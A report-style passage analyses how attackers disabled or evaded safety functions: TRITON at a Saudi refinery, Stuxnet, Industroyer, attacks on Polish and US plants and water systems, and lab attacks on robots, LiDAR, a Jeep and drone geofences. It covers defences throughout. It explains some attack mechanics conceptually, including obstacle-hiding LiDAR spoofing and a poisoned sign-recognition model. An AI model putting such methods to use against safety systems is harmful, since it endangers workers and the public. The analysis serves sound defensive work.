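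But the industrial security consultant Ralph Langner points out in Dark Reading (2018) that an attacker can shut down a plant more easily than with TRITON, by creating a condition to which the safety system responds. The intruders had also caused a shutdown by accident in June, and could have repeated it if lost production had been their goal. Instead they returned with an updated version of TRITON, which installed hidden remote access that is useful only while the controller keeps running.

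The attackers may have wanted to remove the protection and leave the plant running. Production would then have continued as normal until an ordinary fault required a shutdown and none happened, though the attackers would have had to wait for that fault. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Dark Reading that the attackers were moving towards removing safety logic and did not mean to crash the system. Their choice of equipment fits this, since the controllers oversaw burner management and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction can cause an explosion or release toxic gas.

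After disabling the safety instrumented system, an attacker can use the ordinary control system to push the process beyond its limits instead of waiting for an upset to happen. CISA thinks TRITON was probably one part of such an attack, and that a companion tool for the control system very likely existed. One of TRITON's files contains error-checking functions that TRITON did not use when communicating with the controllers. The file may therefore come from a wider project, although CISA says it cannot substantiate this.

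The intruders' route supports CISA's view, because the workstation they took over belonged to the control system. CyberScoop also quotes a US Treasury statement alleging that they tried to disrupt the distributed control system as well as the SIS. A SIS's risk reduction depends on its independence from the control system, which such an attack would have removed.

The evidence suggests the attackers were more likely trying to disable the protection than to cause a false shutdown. A paired attack is plausible but unproven, since investigators never recovered the final payload, the code that would have caused the damage. Even a working payload might not have led to a disaster, because refineries also have mechanical protection such as pressure relief valves. Jeffries and colleagues therefore list MITRE's *Loss of Safety* as a potential outcome and *Loss of Productivity and Revenue* as the actual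 one.

### Sanctions and an indictment

In January 2018, a researcher at the security company CyberX suspected that Iran was behind the attack, partly because of timestamps he had reconstructed from the code. Later that year, Mandiant concluded with high confidence that Russia's Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) had developed the malware.

The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020. The law firm Orrick's summary, *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020), says the Treasury relied on a law against undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. The sanctions block the institute's property under US jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with it. According to Threatpost, the Treasury said the institute had supported the attack and also linked TRITON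 to the probing of US facilities.

On 24 March 2022, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment that a grand jury had returned in June 2021. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* names Evgeny Viktorovich Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. He faces one count each of conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to do so, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. Prosecutors allege that the malware would have made the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. Such an attack would both disable the safety shutdown and hide the danger from operators.

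The indictment also alleges that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the American company that owned them. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), issued jointly with the FBI and the Department of Energy, states that the agencies knew of no intentional disruption of US energy infrastructure by these attackers. On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, the FBI warned that the group was still targeting energy companies around the world.

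These remain allegations, and the Department of Justice notes that defendants are presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise. The sanctions did not require a trial. But Mandiant had reached the same conclusion about the institute two years before the Treasury acted, so the US government is not the only source of the attribution.

### Was the vendor or the site at fault?

The site had a badly configured firewall, a control workstation that could reach the safety controllers, and controller keys left in the program position. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the site failed to separate the safety network properly and that its poor security practices left the safety instrumented system open to reprogramming. Dragos stressed in 2017 that a controller with its key in the run position would not have accepted the changes, and added that the malware exploited no inherent weakness in Schneider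 Electric's products.

CISA's later analysis contradicts that last point, since the malware did depend on a flaw in the firmware. CISA also found that the protocol for programming the controllers required no authentication or encryption. A site could limit connections to approved network addresses, but this does not stop an intruder who is using an approved workstation. Dragos itself noted that programs for the older controllers typically contained two built-in accounts that the customer could not control. Schneider Electric's own engineers diagnosed a mechanical failure in June.

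Schneider Electric's head of cybersecurity, Andrew Kling, called the attack a problem for the whole industry. That view has some support, since ABB told its own customers that a similar attack could in principle work against its safety systems. Schneider Electric released a controller version that addressed the flaw in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use and still vulnerable.

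Both sides have a point, because the faults in site practice and product design mattered at different stages. Site practice let the intruders reach the controllers and load their code, and the product's design then let them turn that access into hidden control of the firmware. The site could have prevented this attack by setting a few keys correctly. But people sometimes leave a key in the wrong position, and a safety controller should not depend so heavily on them never making that mistake.

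### Where a defence would have broken the chain

The FBI, the joint advisory, and Jeffries and colleagues recommend measures that would have interrupted the attack at almost every step:

| Step in the attack | Measure that would have interrupted it |
|---|---|
| From the internet to the office network | A correctly configured firewall, and a second proof of identity for remote logins |
| From the office network to the control workstation | Separate networks, with a one-way link that lets measurements out and no commands in |
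| From the control workstation to the safety controllers | A dedicated workstation for the SIS, connected only to the safety network |
| Running the disguised program on a workstation | A list of approved programs, with all others blocked |
| Loading code onto the controllers | Keys in the run position, regular checks of the keys, and an alarm on the operator display whenever a key is in the program position |
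| Continuing after the June shutdown | An investigation that treats a cyberattack as a possible cause |
| Turning a disabled SIS into physical damage | Relief valves and shutdown circuits built from relays |

The key would have been the cheapest of these barriers, and an alarm would have alerted operators that it was in the wrong position. But the key protects the controllers only in the run position, and engineers have to turn it to make legitimate changes. An intruder already on the workstation can wait for that moment. Keeping the SIS workstation off every other network prevents a remote attacker from doing this, provided that staff also scan the USB drives and discs they bring to it.

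Of the measures in the table, only the relief valves and relay circuits would still have worked if the intruders had gained full control of the safety controllers. They also don't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

Staff at the plant had many chances to notice the attack before the August shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 traces that the intruders' methods could have left by then, and considers 14 of them relatively easy to spot. It estimates that staff could have understood the attack in less than ten days if they had noticed these traces earlier. The laboratory's analysts had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew what they were looking for.

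A clearer sign of the intrusion came in June, when a safety controller shut down the refinery. The engineers had a week to find out why. They might have exposed the intrusion two months earlier by comparing the controller's program and firmware with trusted copies and checking which computers had recently connected to it. Plants can run both checks when investigating any shutdown without a confirmed physical cause, provided they do so before anyone resets the controller.

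## How did other industrial attacks disable protection?

TRITON gave intruders control of a plant's safety controllers, but investigators never found the code that would have caused damage. Other attackers have interfered with protection by easier routes. In the cases below, the protection ran on ordinary industrial controllers or on protective relays on power lines, and some attackers reached it without purpose-built malware.

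### The isolation valves at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An early variant, uploaded to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal in 2007, attacked the centrifuges' protection system. Most accounts focus on the later variant, which changed the centrifuges' speed, but Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, rates the earlier routine as roughly ten times more complex.

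Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke down constantly, so the plant had to keep running despite the failures. Engineers grouped the centrifuges into cascades of 164, each divided into 15 stages. Each centrifuge had three fast-acting valves that closed when vibration indicated a rotor problem, cutting that centrifuge off from the pipes while the rest kept running. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure in the others, which could tolerate only a small increase. Iran therefore gave every stage an exhaust valve, which opened when a sensor measured too much pressure and released gas until the reading returned to normal.

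The early variant infected the Siemens controllers that operated these valves and read the pressure sensors. Each controller served up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The malware placed itself between the controller's original program and the plant. Most of the time it let signals through, but during an attack it stopped the original program from reading the real sensors or moving the valves.

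The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, which draws on an analysis by the security company Symantec, describes how the attackers then used the valves that protected a cascade from one bad centrifuge to damage the good ones. The malware closed all 330 valves on 110 of a cascade's centrifuges and left the valves on the other 54 open. That would drive up the pressure, and the program that should have opened the exhaust valves had lost contact with them.

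The attack ended after a fixed time or when certain conditions occurred, including a fivefold rise in pressure near the point where gas enters the cascade. The institute estimates the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr, or roughly 27 to 40 millibar. If the wall pressure rose in the same proportion, it would reach 130 to 200 millibar. According to Langner, the gas solidifies at about 100 millibar at room temperature, so damage could occur well before the pressure reached the attackers' limit.

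The monitoring screen at Natanz showed a running centrifuge as a green dot and an isolated one as a grey dot. A few grey dots did not worry staff, and two are visible in an official press photograph from 2008. More than a hundred in one cascade would have caused concern, but the malware hid them by replaying recorded normal readings while the attack ran.

Nobody outside the plant knows how much damage this variant did. Langner notes that no information exists on how many controllers it infected, and that the centrifuge problems in international inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The only known limit on the harm was the one the attackers had programmed. An exhaust valve with its own pressure switch, wired independently of the infected controllers, would have opened regardless of the malware.

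The later variant left the protection system alone and drove the rotors to damaging speeds. Langner speculated that by then its creators cared less about being discovered. He also expected other attackers to copy the tactics, and argued that they would not need a state's resources.

### Protective relays in Ukraine

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line or transformer and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. It is the grid's equivalent of the safety controller, although a substation has many relays.

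On 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE cut the power at a transmission substation near Kyiv. According to LMU's *OT Security Notes*, the city lost about 200 megawatts, a fifth of its consumption, for an hour. The conference paper *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls these direct effects unimpressive for malware with so much potential. An attack on the Ukrainian grid a year earlier had caused outages of up to six hours.

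SecurityWeek lists three of the malware's tools. The first opened circuit breakers by sending commands through remote terminal units, which pass commands and measurements between a substation and a distant control room. The second deleted configuration files to slow recovery. The third exploited a known flaw in Siemens protective relays. In its first analysis, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), Dragos treated the attack as a possible proof of concept and noted that operators could fall back on manual operation.

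Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the attackers meant to cause the blackout by opening the breakers, and then to disable the relays before anyone restored the power. In his reading, engineers would reconnect the lines by hand, probably in a hurry and without a reliable view of the substation. Current would then flow through equipment with no working relay, and a fault that a relay normally clears in a fraction of a second could destroy a transformer.

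The order of events is a good reason to take Slowik's theory seriously. A dead line needs no protection, so disabling its relays adds little to the blackout and matters mainly when the current returns. But the attackers may also have wanted to slow the repair, since cautious engineers would not reconnect a line whose relays did not respond. Even if Slowik is right about the plan, it could destroy equipment only if a fault or an overload occurred while the line was live and its relays were disabled.

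Dragos writes that the relay attack failed as implemented, which suggests that the attackers made a mistake in their tool, not that a defence stopped them. The failure offers little reassurance because attackers can correct such a mistake. Updating the relays would have removed the flaw that the attack targeted.

### Disabled relays and stopped controllers in Poland

Nine years later, attackers did disable protective relays. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

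Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that is usually unstaffed. The attackers got in through remote-access devices that were exposed to the internet and required only a password. In two cases, according to CERT Polska, they deleted files that the protective relays needed, using a built-in account that still had its factory password. The relays shut down and could not restart. If the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations, the relays would have disabled this account automatically.

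The attackers also wrecked the remote terminal units, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating, which was the best outcome for customers, but it may mean that two substations kept carrying power with a relay out of action, relying on whatever other protection they had. *Escalation of Cyber Sabotage*, from OMICRON, a company that sells security products for substations, adds that operators must be able to curtail or disconnect such plants quickly when the grid is in trouble, and that they may have been unable to do so for a time.

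Factors beyond the attackers' reach did most to limit the harm. CERT Polska calculates that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped supplying power at the same time. At the large heating plant, security software on the office computers recognised and blocked the attackers' file-destroying program.

A smaller heating plant fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with power producers, then entered the plant through a poorly secured controller. After exploring for a week, they switched several PLCs to their stop setting and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down.

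In this report's terms, this was a false stop. Contractors were working at the plant that morning, and the company at first blamed them, as engineers at the Saudi refinery had blamed a mechanical failure. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and none of the 50,000 residents lost heating. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

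Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a group that Symantec calls Dragonfly. Dragos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, ELECTRUM, which it also holds responsible for the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine. If Dragos is right, the group that failed to disable relays in 2016 later succeeded by using a factory password.

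### The shutdown logic in US controllers

The 2026 campaign against US water, energy and government sites is the most important of these cases for stop functions, because the attackers removed protection and left the process running. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies first warned of it on 7 April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). At that stage, they reported that the attackers had falsified the data on operator displays and copied project files from PLCs. These files contain a controller's program and settings.

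On 22 July, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies reported that the FBI had observed the attackers loading an altered project file onto a PLC at one US site. The file kept the controller's normal logic but included new instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. The agencies also said the attackers' changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without operators being warned. They did not say how many sites this affected.

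Such a change is hard to notice. The agencies do not say which processes the attackers altered, but a hypothetical pump that fills a water tank shows why. One part of the program starts the pump when the level drops, and another stops it when the tank is nearly full. A third part cuts off the pump and sounds an alarm if the water reaches an emergency level. If someone overrides only the third part, the pump starts and stops as before. When the ordinary stop fails, perhaps because a level sensor sticks, the tank overflows and no alarm sounds.

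Some of the changes were in reusable blocks of code, which an engineer writes once and calls from many places in a program. A change to one block takes effect everywhere the program uses it, and a colleague who checks only the main program may miss the change.

The attackers rented servers, installed the PLC makers' own programming software on them and connected to badly configured controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet. The targets included PLCs from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The agencies stress that they are not reporting a new flaw in any of these products. Their first recommendations are to take the controllers off the internet and to leave any mode switch in the run position.

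Operators saw false values on their displays or received no alarm when they should have. Some victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. The agencies mention no injuries or destroyed equipment, and they don't explain why the harm was limited. One likely reason is that disabling a shutdown causes damage only if the process exceeds its limits, and the agencies don't describe an attacker deliberately making that happen. Some sites may also have had float switches or relief valves that worked without the PLC, although the agencies don't mention any.

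The agencies classify the advisory's most serious finding, the altered logic, under *Data Manipulation* in MITRE's catalogue. *Inhibit Response Function* does not appear in their tables, so anyone who counts attacks on stop functions by MITRE label would miss this attack.

### How this differs from TRITON

The shutdown and alarm logic that the attackers disabled was part of the programs in ordinary PLCs, the same devices that ran the process. The advisory describes no dedicated safety controller, so the attackers did not have to break into a separate safety system. One connection and one altered file were enough to keep the pumps running and remove the limits on them.

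The 2026 attackers changed shutdown logic using software that any customer of the PLC makers can install. TRITON took far more work, but its operators never changed the refinery's shutdown logic.

The two cases therefore have different implications for safety controllers. The 2026 campaign shows that a site can depend on shutdown logic that lacks the separation of a SIS and is only as secure as the PLC it runs on. It doesn't show that attackers can now defeat a certified SIS. Staff at such sites may know their protection as "the high-level cut-out" and may never have checked which device runs it.

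A SIS could face a similar attack if it comes from the same manufacturer as ordinary PLCs and uses the same engineering software. The Siemens controllers in the agencies' August 2026 warning include safety models, but the agencies do not report that any safety program was altered.

### Locked-out water utilities

Four days after the July update, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* reports that the attackers locked operators out and disrupted the plants, although water still reached residents. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that the attackers changed PLC passwords and network addresses so that staff could not reach the controllers. It adds that some utilities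 had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period.

Some utilities told residents to boil their water, although Minnesota officials said the attacks had not affected its safety. The utilities may have issued the notices as a precaution, because a utility that has lost contact with its treatment controls cannot be sure that its water is safe.

Nobody has reported disabled shutdown logic in these incidents. The lockouts remove a different part of the protection, because staff can no longer use the controller to stop a pump or correct a chemical dose. They can still walk to the pump and switch it off. The FBI and Minnesota have not publicly named a culprit, so it is unclear whether the lockouts belong to the campaign in the advisory. Researchers who blame the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers base that on the timing and choice of targets.

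### Unit 42's account of the attackers

On 30 November 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the network security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*. The report attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers and adds targets in the United Kingdom. US officials have tied this group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but in their 2026 advisory they describe the group's earlier attacks only as similar to this campaign.

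Most of the new findings concern preparation. According to IntelFusions' summary, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of rented servers with commercial engineering software installed. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 65 machines from six European hosting companies. Every month between March and June 2026, one server in Switzerland gained tools for another type of industrial equipment.

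That server also appears in the agencies' July list of addresses linked to the attackers. The match supports Unit 42's claim that it was looking at the same campaign, but does not independently confirm it, since the researchers could have started from the official list.

Unit 42 thinks the group probably connected to its victims through standard engineering software, in which case the traffic would look much like an engineer's normal session. Defenders who search for malicious programs could therefore miss the attack. A session from a rented server abroad is still suspicious, and so is a program change that nobody at the site requested.

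Unit 42 adds little evidence that the attackers disabled protection. IntelFusions notes that Unit 42's researchers cite CISA for the claim that the attackers rewrote safety logic, so the Unit 42 and CISA publications should count as one piece of evidence on this point.

In its earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, the group left a political message on the screens of Israeli-made controllers, as CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* recounts. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies now say that the attackers also compromised at least 75 devices in that campaign and replaced valid control programs with their own. Unit 42 therefore oversimplifies the earlier campaign when it describes an evolution from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. By 2026, the attackers were taking more care to preserve the normal logic, which makes tampering harder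 to notice. A site may run for months on a program that has lost only its emergency shutdown, whereas a slogan on a controller's screen gets attention within minutes.

### The compressors at an Israeli food producer

In 2026, an attack on the refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer caused liquid carbon dioxide to destroy the compressors. The intruder only had to put valves into manual mode, which took even less work than altering the program. Manual mode is a normal feature that lets a technician test a valve or work around a failed sensor, but it also prevents the automatic program from closing the valve again, however dangerous the conditions become.

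According to Help Net Security, the intruder also changed the central controller's login, so the operators could not use the controller to undo the setting. The compressors' other protections, if any, did not save them. A time limit on manual mode might have closed the valves again if the intruder could not change the limit.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Protection | What the attackers did | What operators saw | Harm | What limited the harm |
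|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, early Stuxnet | Isolation and exhaust valves on the centrifuges | Closed most isolation valves and cut the original program off from sensors and valves | Recorded normal readings | Unknown | The attackers' own end conditions |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Protective relays | Opened breakers, then tried to disable the relays | Loss of remote control | One-hour blackout in part of Kyiv | Manual operation; an apparent error in the relay attack |
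| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Protective relays | Deleted the relays' files at two sites and wrecked remote terminal units at many | Loss of contact with the farms | Damaged equipment; no loss of power | Generation that did not depend on the wrecked units; a large grid |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Control by PLCs and staff | Stopped the PLCs and locked them with passwords | A shutdown that looked like a contractor's mistake | Turbine outage | Backups of the programs and a quick response |
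| US water, energy and government sites, 2026 | Shutdown and alarm logic in ordinary PLCs | Overrode or disabled the logic and kept normal functions | False values and missing alarms | Disruption and financial loss at some sites | Not reported |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Automatic valve control | Fixed valves open in manual mode and changed the login | A controller they could not log in to | Destroyed compressors | No effective barrier reported |

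Stuxnet and CRASHOVERRIDE needed malware written for particular industrial equipment, but the later attackers relied mostly on legitimate tools: programming software, built-in accounts, manual modes and password settings. A defence that only looks for malicious software would have missed the change to the US shutdown logic and the refrigeration valves. Equipment-specific malware may still be in use, however, because a well-hidden example could go undetected for years, as the early Stuxnet variant did.

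In most of the cases, operators could no longer see the true state of the equipment. The grid companies lost contact with the equipment at the Polish farms, which at least told them that something was wrong. At Natanz and at some of the US sites, the displays showed plausible false values. When a stop has been disabled, false readings are more dangerous than a lost connection because operators who see normal values are less likely to go and inspect the machine. The simplest check on false readings is a gauge that does not pass its reading through the compromised controller.

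The harm depended largely on what the attackers could not reach. Manual switching restored power in Kyiv, and stored copies of the PLC programs restarted the Polish turbine. The Israeli compressors had no effective protection beyond the attackers' reach and were destroyed. Natanz fits this pattern less well because the attackers chose when to stop. The US campaign does not yet support it, because neither the agencies nor the victims have said whether a relief valve, a float switch or luck kept those sites safe. Until they do, nobody can tell how close any of the sites came to an accident.

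## How have the stops of robots, vehicles and drones been defeated in tests?

Researchers have attacked their own cars, robot arms and humanoids, mostly in laboratories. They can watch a protection fail and know exactly what access the attack required, whereas investigators of the industrial attacks had to work out afterwards which protection had failed. But researchers tend to stop before anything breaks, so some of the best-known tests ended just before a stop function would have had to act.

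### Stored limits on a collaborative arm

A collaborative robot has no fence, so the people around it rely on stored limits on its speed, force and momentum, and on virtual planes that its arm must not cross. The company that installs the robot sets these limits and locks them with a password.

In August 2017, the security company IOActive published *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, which describes an attack on three Universal Robots arms, the UR3, UR5 and UR10. An attacker who could reach the robot over the network but had no password could combine six flaws to take over its computer and replace the file that held its safety limits, virtual planes and emergency input settings.

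Installers often write the checksum of the approved settings on the robot, so that anyone can later check whether the settings have changed. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it normally changes when the file does. IOActive altered the settings file without changing its checksum. This kind of checksum catches accidental changes, but someone who knows the formula can make changes that it doesn't detect.

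IOActive's claim that it also disabled the emergency buttons and sensors is harder to assess. Its researcher ran the example on the maker's simulator, which uses the robot's real control software but has no wired stop circuit. The post also says the affected inputs switch the robot to a "reduced" mode, which is not a standstill. The work is good evidence that a network intruder could remove the limits on speed and force, but weaker evidence that the emergency button on a real arm would have failed.

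Losing the safety limits is dangerous in itself. IOActive cites a Montreal laboratory's finding that even the UR5, one of the smaller robot arms, can fracture a skull at low speed.

IOActive reported the flaws in January 2017, and Universal Robots had not fixed them seven months later. In Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, the company's general manager said that it was aware of the report and that its products undergo rigorous safety certification. But safety certification has not traditionally assumed an attacker. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that Rethink Robotics, another maker in the study, had fixed its flaws by February, although the researchers did not test the new version.

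### A false display on a caged arm

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues attacked a real ABB IRB 140, a six-axis arm that lifts up to six kilograms and has to operate inside a cage. They assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over a network but had no valid login.

Researchers took over the main computer of a robot's controller and used it to change the software on the teach pendant. The pendant's screen then showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off, although it was in automatic mode with the motors on. A technician who believed the screen might walk up to an arm that an intruder could start at any moment.

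The intruder did not get past the safety board, which consists mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users cannot reprogram. The emergency-stop button is wired to this board, so an operator who saw the arm move could still have halted it. But Quarta and colleagues warn that an operator misled by the screen will react too slowly to a sudden movement.

The software protection did worse. The controller monitors the arm's speed and position, but an intruder with control of the main computer could bypass the integrity checks in the monitoring routines. The team prepared false calibration values that would drive the joints past their physical limits. They did not test the values on the robot, because the set-up had cost around $75,000 and safety rules barred experiments whose results they could not predict. Instead, they showed the values to a laboratory technician, whose informed opinion was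 that they would damage the robot.

ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them before publication, though the paper notes that some were hard to remove without breaking the controller's startup process. *Rogue Robots*, by TrendAI, the security company that took part in the research, singles out ABB for welcoming the team's suggestions.

Newer designs may be more exposed than the caged arm. The IRB 140 has a keyed switch for changing between manual and automatic mode, but operators of ABB's YuMi, a collaborative robot, change modes on the pendant's screen. The team had no YuMi to test, but they suspected from its software that an intruder could change the mode without the operator. Since the YuMi needs no cage, a person may be within reach when the mode changes.

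The team also surveyed robot users and received 20 replies. About 30 per cent found the standard safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60 per cent had customised them. The team acknowledges that such a small sample proves little, but the replies fit the pattern of staff loosening a stop because it gets in the way. A search of public internet-scanning services also found 28 robots from major makers that their owners had left exposed to outsiders.

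### A warehouse robot with a default password

The clearest example of a vulnerable protective stop comes from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), whose machines resemble the warehouse robot described earlier. Until June 2020, MiR shipped them with a default password on the safety PLC, a flaw listed publicly as CVE-2020-10276.

NIST's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) states that the password for the robot's safety PLC was easy to find, for instance in manuals. Anyone who could reach the PLC could use the password to load a manipulated program that no longer stopped the robot when an object came too close. This attack did not require a previously unknown firmware flaw like the one the attackers at the Saudi refinery needed to control its safety controllers.

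The robot would still drive around pallets and people, because its navigation computer would still receive the laser scanner's measurements, and staff would see that it seemed to detect them. The missing stop would matter when the navigation software made a mistake, or when someone stepped out too late for it to react. NIST therefore describes the change as hard to detect before an incident. It adds that an attacker could also alter the scanner's configuration, and so move a threshold as well as disable the stop.

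This also complicates routine testing. If a supervisor puts a box in the robot's path and the robot halts, the navigation software may have stopped it, not the safety controller. A useful test has to show that the safety controller cut the power, for example by checking that the contactors opened.

The attacker needed access to the robot's internal network. According to MiR's *PSA-007* (2021), a second flaw could provide that access through the robot's own Wi-Fi, so an attacker might only need to be within radio range. MiR rates the password flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* rates it at 8.8, assuming the attacker is on a neighbouring network, and warns that exploits for the flaws in its advisory are publicly available.

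MiR robots shipped since June 2020 have unique passwords, but owners of older ones have to change theirs by hand. MiR lists every software version as affected, so installing the latest robot software alone may leave the old password in the safety PLC.

The speed of MiR's response is disputed. MITRE's *RVD#2558* credits the discovery to Bernhard Dieber of the Austrian research institute Joanneum Research. Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* claims that MiR ignored several outside reports of critical flaws in 2019. Alias Robotics sells robot security and was campaigning against MiR at the time, so its account needs some caution. MiR changed the passwords on new robots in the month the flaw became public, but it did not issue its own advisory to existing owners until May 2021, eleven months later.

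### Hiding an obstacle from the sensor

The attacks above change something inside the machine. A stop that relies on detecting obstacles can also be defeated from outside, by keeping the sensor from detecting the obstacle. The controller and brakes still work, but nothing triggers them.

Most driverless cars use LiDAR, a laser scanner that builds a cloud of points by timing the echoes of its light pulses. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) explains how an attacker with a laser can make an object vanish. The laser sends false echoes that arrive before the real one, so the receiver discards the real one. If the false points seem to lie right next to the sensor, the driving software filters them out too, leaving what looks like empty road. Researchers at the University of Florida and their partners developed the attack and say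 it was the first to make a vehicle's LiDAR delete obstacles (University of Florida, 2022). The attack created a blind spot large enough to hide a moving pedestrian.

In the tests with moving vehicles, the attack removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent, according to *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the peer-reviewed USENIX Security Symposium. The blind spot could span up to 45 degrees. The attack worked against three obstacle-detection programs and beat two existing defences.

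*You Can't See Me* tested the attack at low speed and short range. The researchers mounted the LiDAR on a small robot moving at 0.1 metres per second and on a car driving at about 5 kilometres per hour. Both started 5 metres from the obstacle, and the attacker's laser stood at the side, also 5 metres ahead. For safety, the car drove towards a traffic cone. Even under these conditions, in several frames the obstacle did not disappear completely because the laser was not aimed precisely enough. A car in town traffic needs far more than 5 metres to stop, so an attacker would have to hide the obstacle while the car was much further away and track a faster target.

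Those leftover points could matter more to a warehouse robot than to a car. A car's software has to recognise an object in the point cloud, and a tenth of the points may not be enough for that. A robot's safety scanner only has to detect that something is inside its protective field. It could also treat an impossibly close echo as an intrusion and stop the robot, whereas the car's software discards the echo. But the researchers tested the sensors and software of driverless cars, so how a certified safety scanner would respond is unknown.

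Newer LiDARs are still vulnerable. *WIP* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies had tested only one model, the VLP-16. Its attack worked on more recent types, removing over 72 per cent of the points in an area of 10 by 10 metres and hiding real vehicles.

Combining LiDAR with cameras, as many driverless cars do, did not reliably restore the missing obstacle in the tests by Cao and colleagues. They attacked three programs that merge camera and LiDAR data, and all three were vulnerable, even though the camera still had a clear view. How the software settles a disagreement between its sensors matters as much as the number of sensors. If it gives more weight to the LiDAR, the camera adds little protection. A cautious design would slow the car whenever either sensor reported an obstacle, but it would also cause more false stops.

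Vehicles could also share what their sensors detect, so that if an attacker hides a pedestrian from one car, another can report the pedestrian to it. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* takes this approach and assumes the attacker can deceive only one LiDAR at a time. That is reasonable for one person with one laser at the roadside, but not for a well-equipped group.

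Camera-based stops have their own weaknesses because they depend on image-recognition software. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (The Robot Report, 2026), an article sponsored by the security vendor VicOne, describes a 2017 experiment called BadNets. Researchers trained a model on tampered data so that it mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a small pattern. The model read other signs normally, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the fault. The attacker needed access to the training data.

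### The brakes of a Jeep

A car's most important stop function is its brake pedal. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely disable the brakes of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee at low speed. They reached the entertainment system over a mobile phone network and from there sent messages to the computers that control the car. With the brakes disabled, a journalist who had agreed to drive the car ended up in a ditch.

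The brake pedal is connected to the wheels hydraulically, but through valves that the brake computer controls, so false commands to the computer could make the pedal do nothing. The attack did not work at motorway speed because the car's software blocked the command. The researchers had not defeated this safety constraint, which limited what an attacker could have done with the same method.

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software, and the mobile network operator blocked the route that the researchers had used. Neither measure changed the design, in which control computers trust messages on the car's internal network. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on the resilience of such machines, still lists false steering and braking commands among the known attacks on these networks. An entertainment system that could receive data from the control network but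 not send it any would have prevented the attackers from reaching the brakes.

### Drone boundaries held in software

A geofence is a safety constraint that keeps a drone out of restricted areas, such as the airspace around an airport. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not take off inside a restricted area or fly into one. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, built geofences into its drones for years.

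Owners are the people most likely to tamper with a drone's geofence. They have physical access to the drone, unlimited time and a motive to fly where the software forbids it. The limits protect people who have no access to the drone, such as airline passengers. In 2017, hobbyists circulated modified software and settings that removed DJI's limits on location and altitude. DJI released updates that closed the gaps, but some owners avoided installing them.

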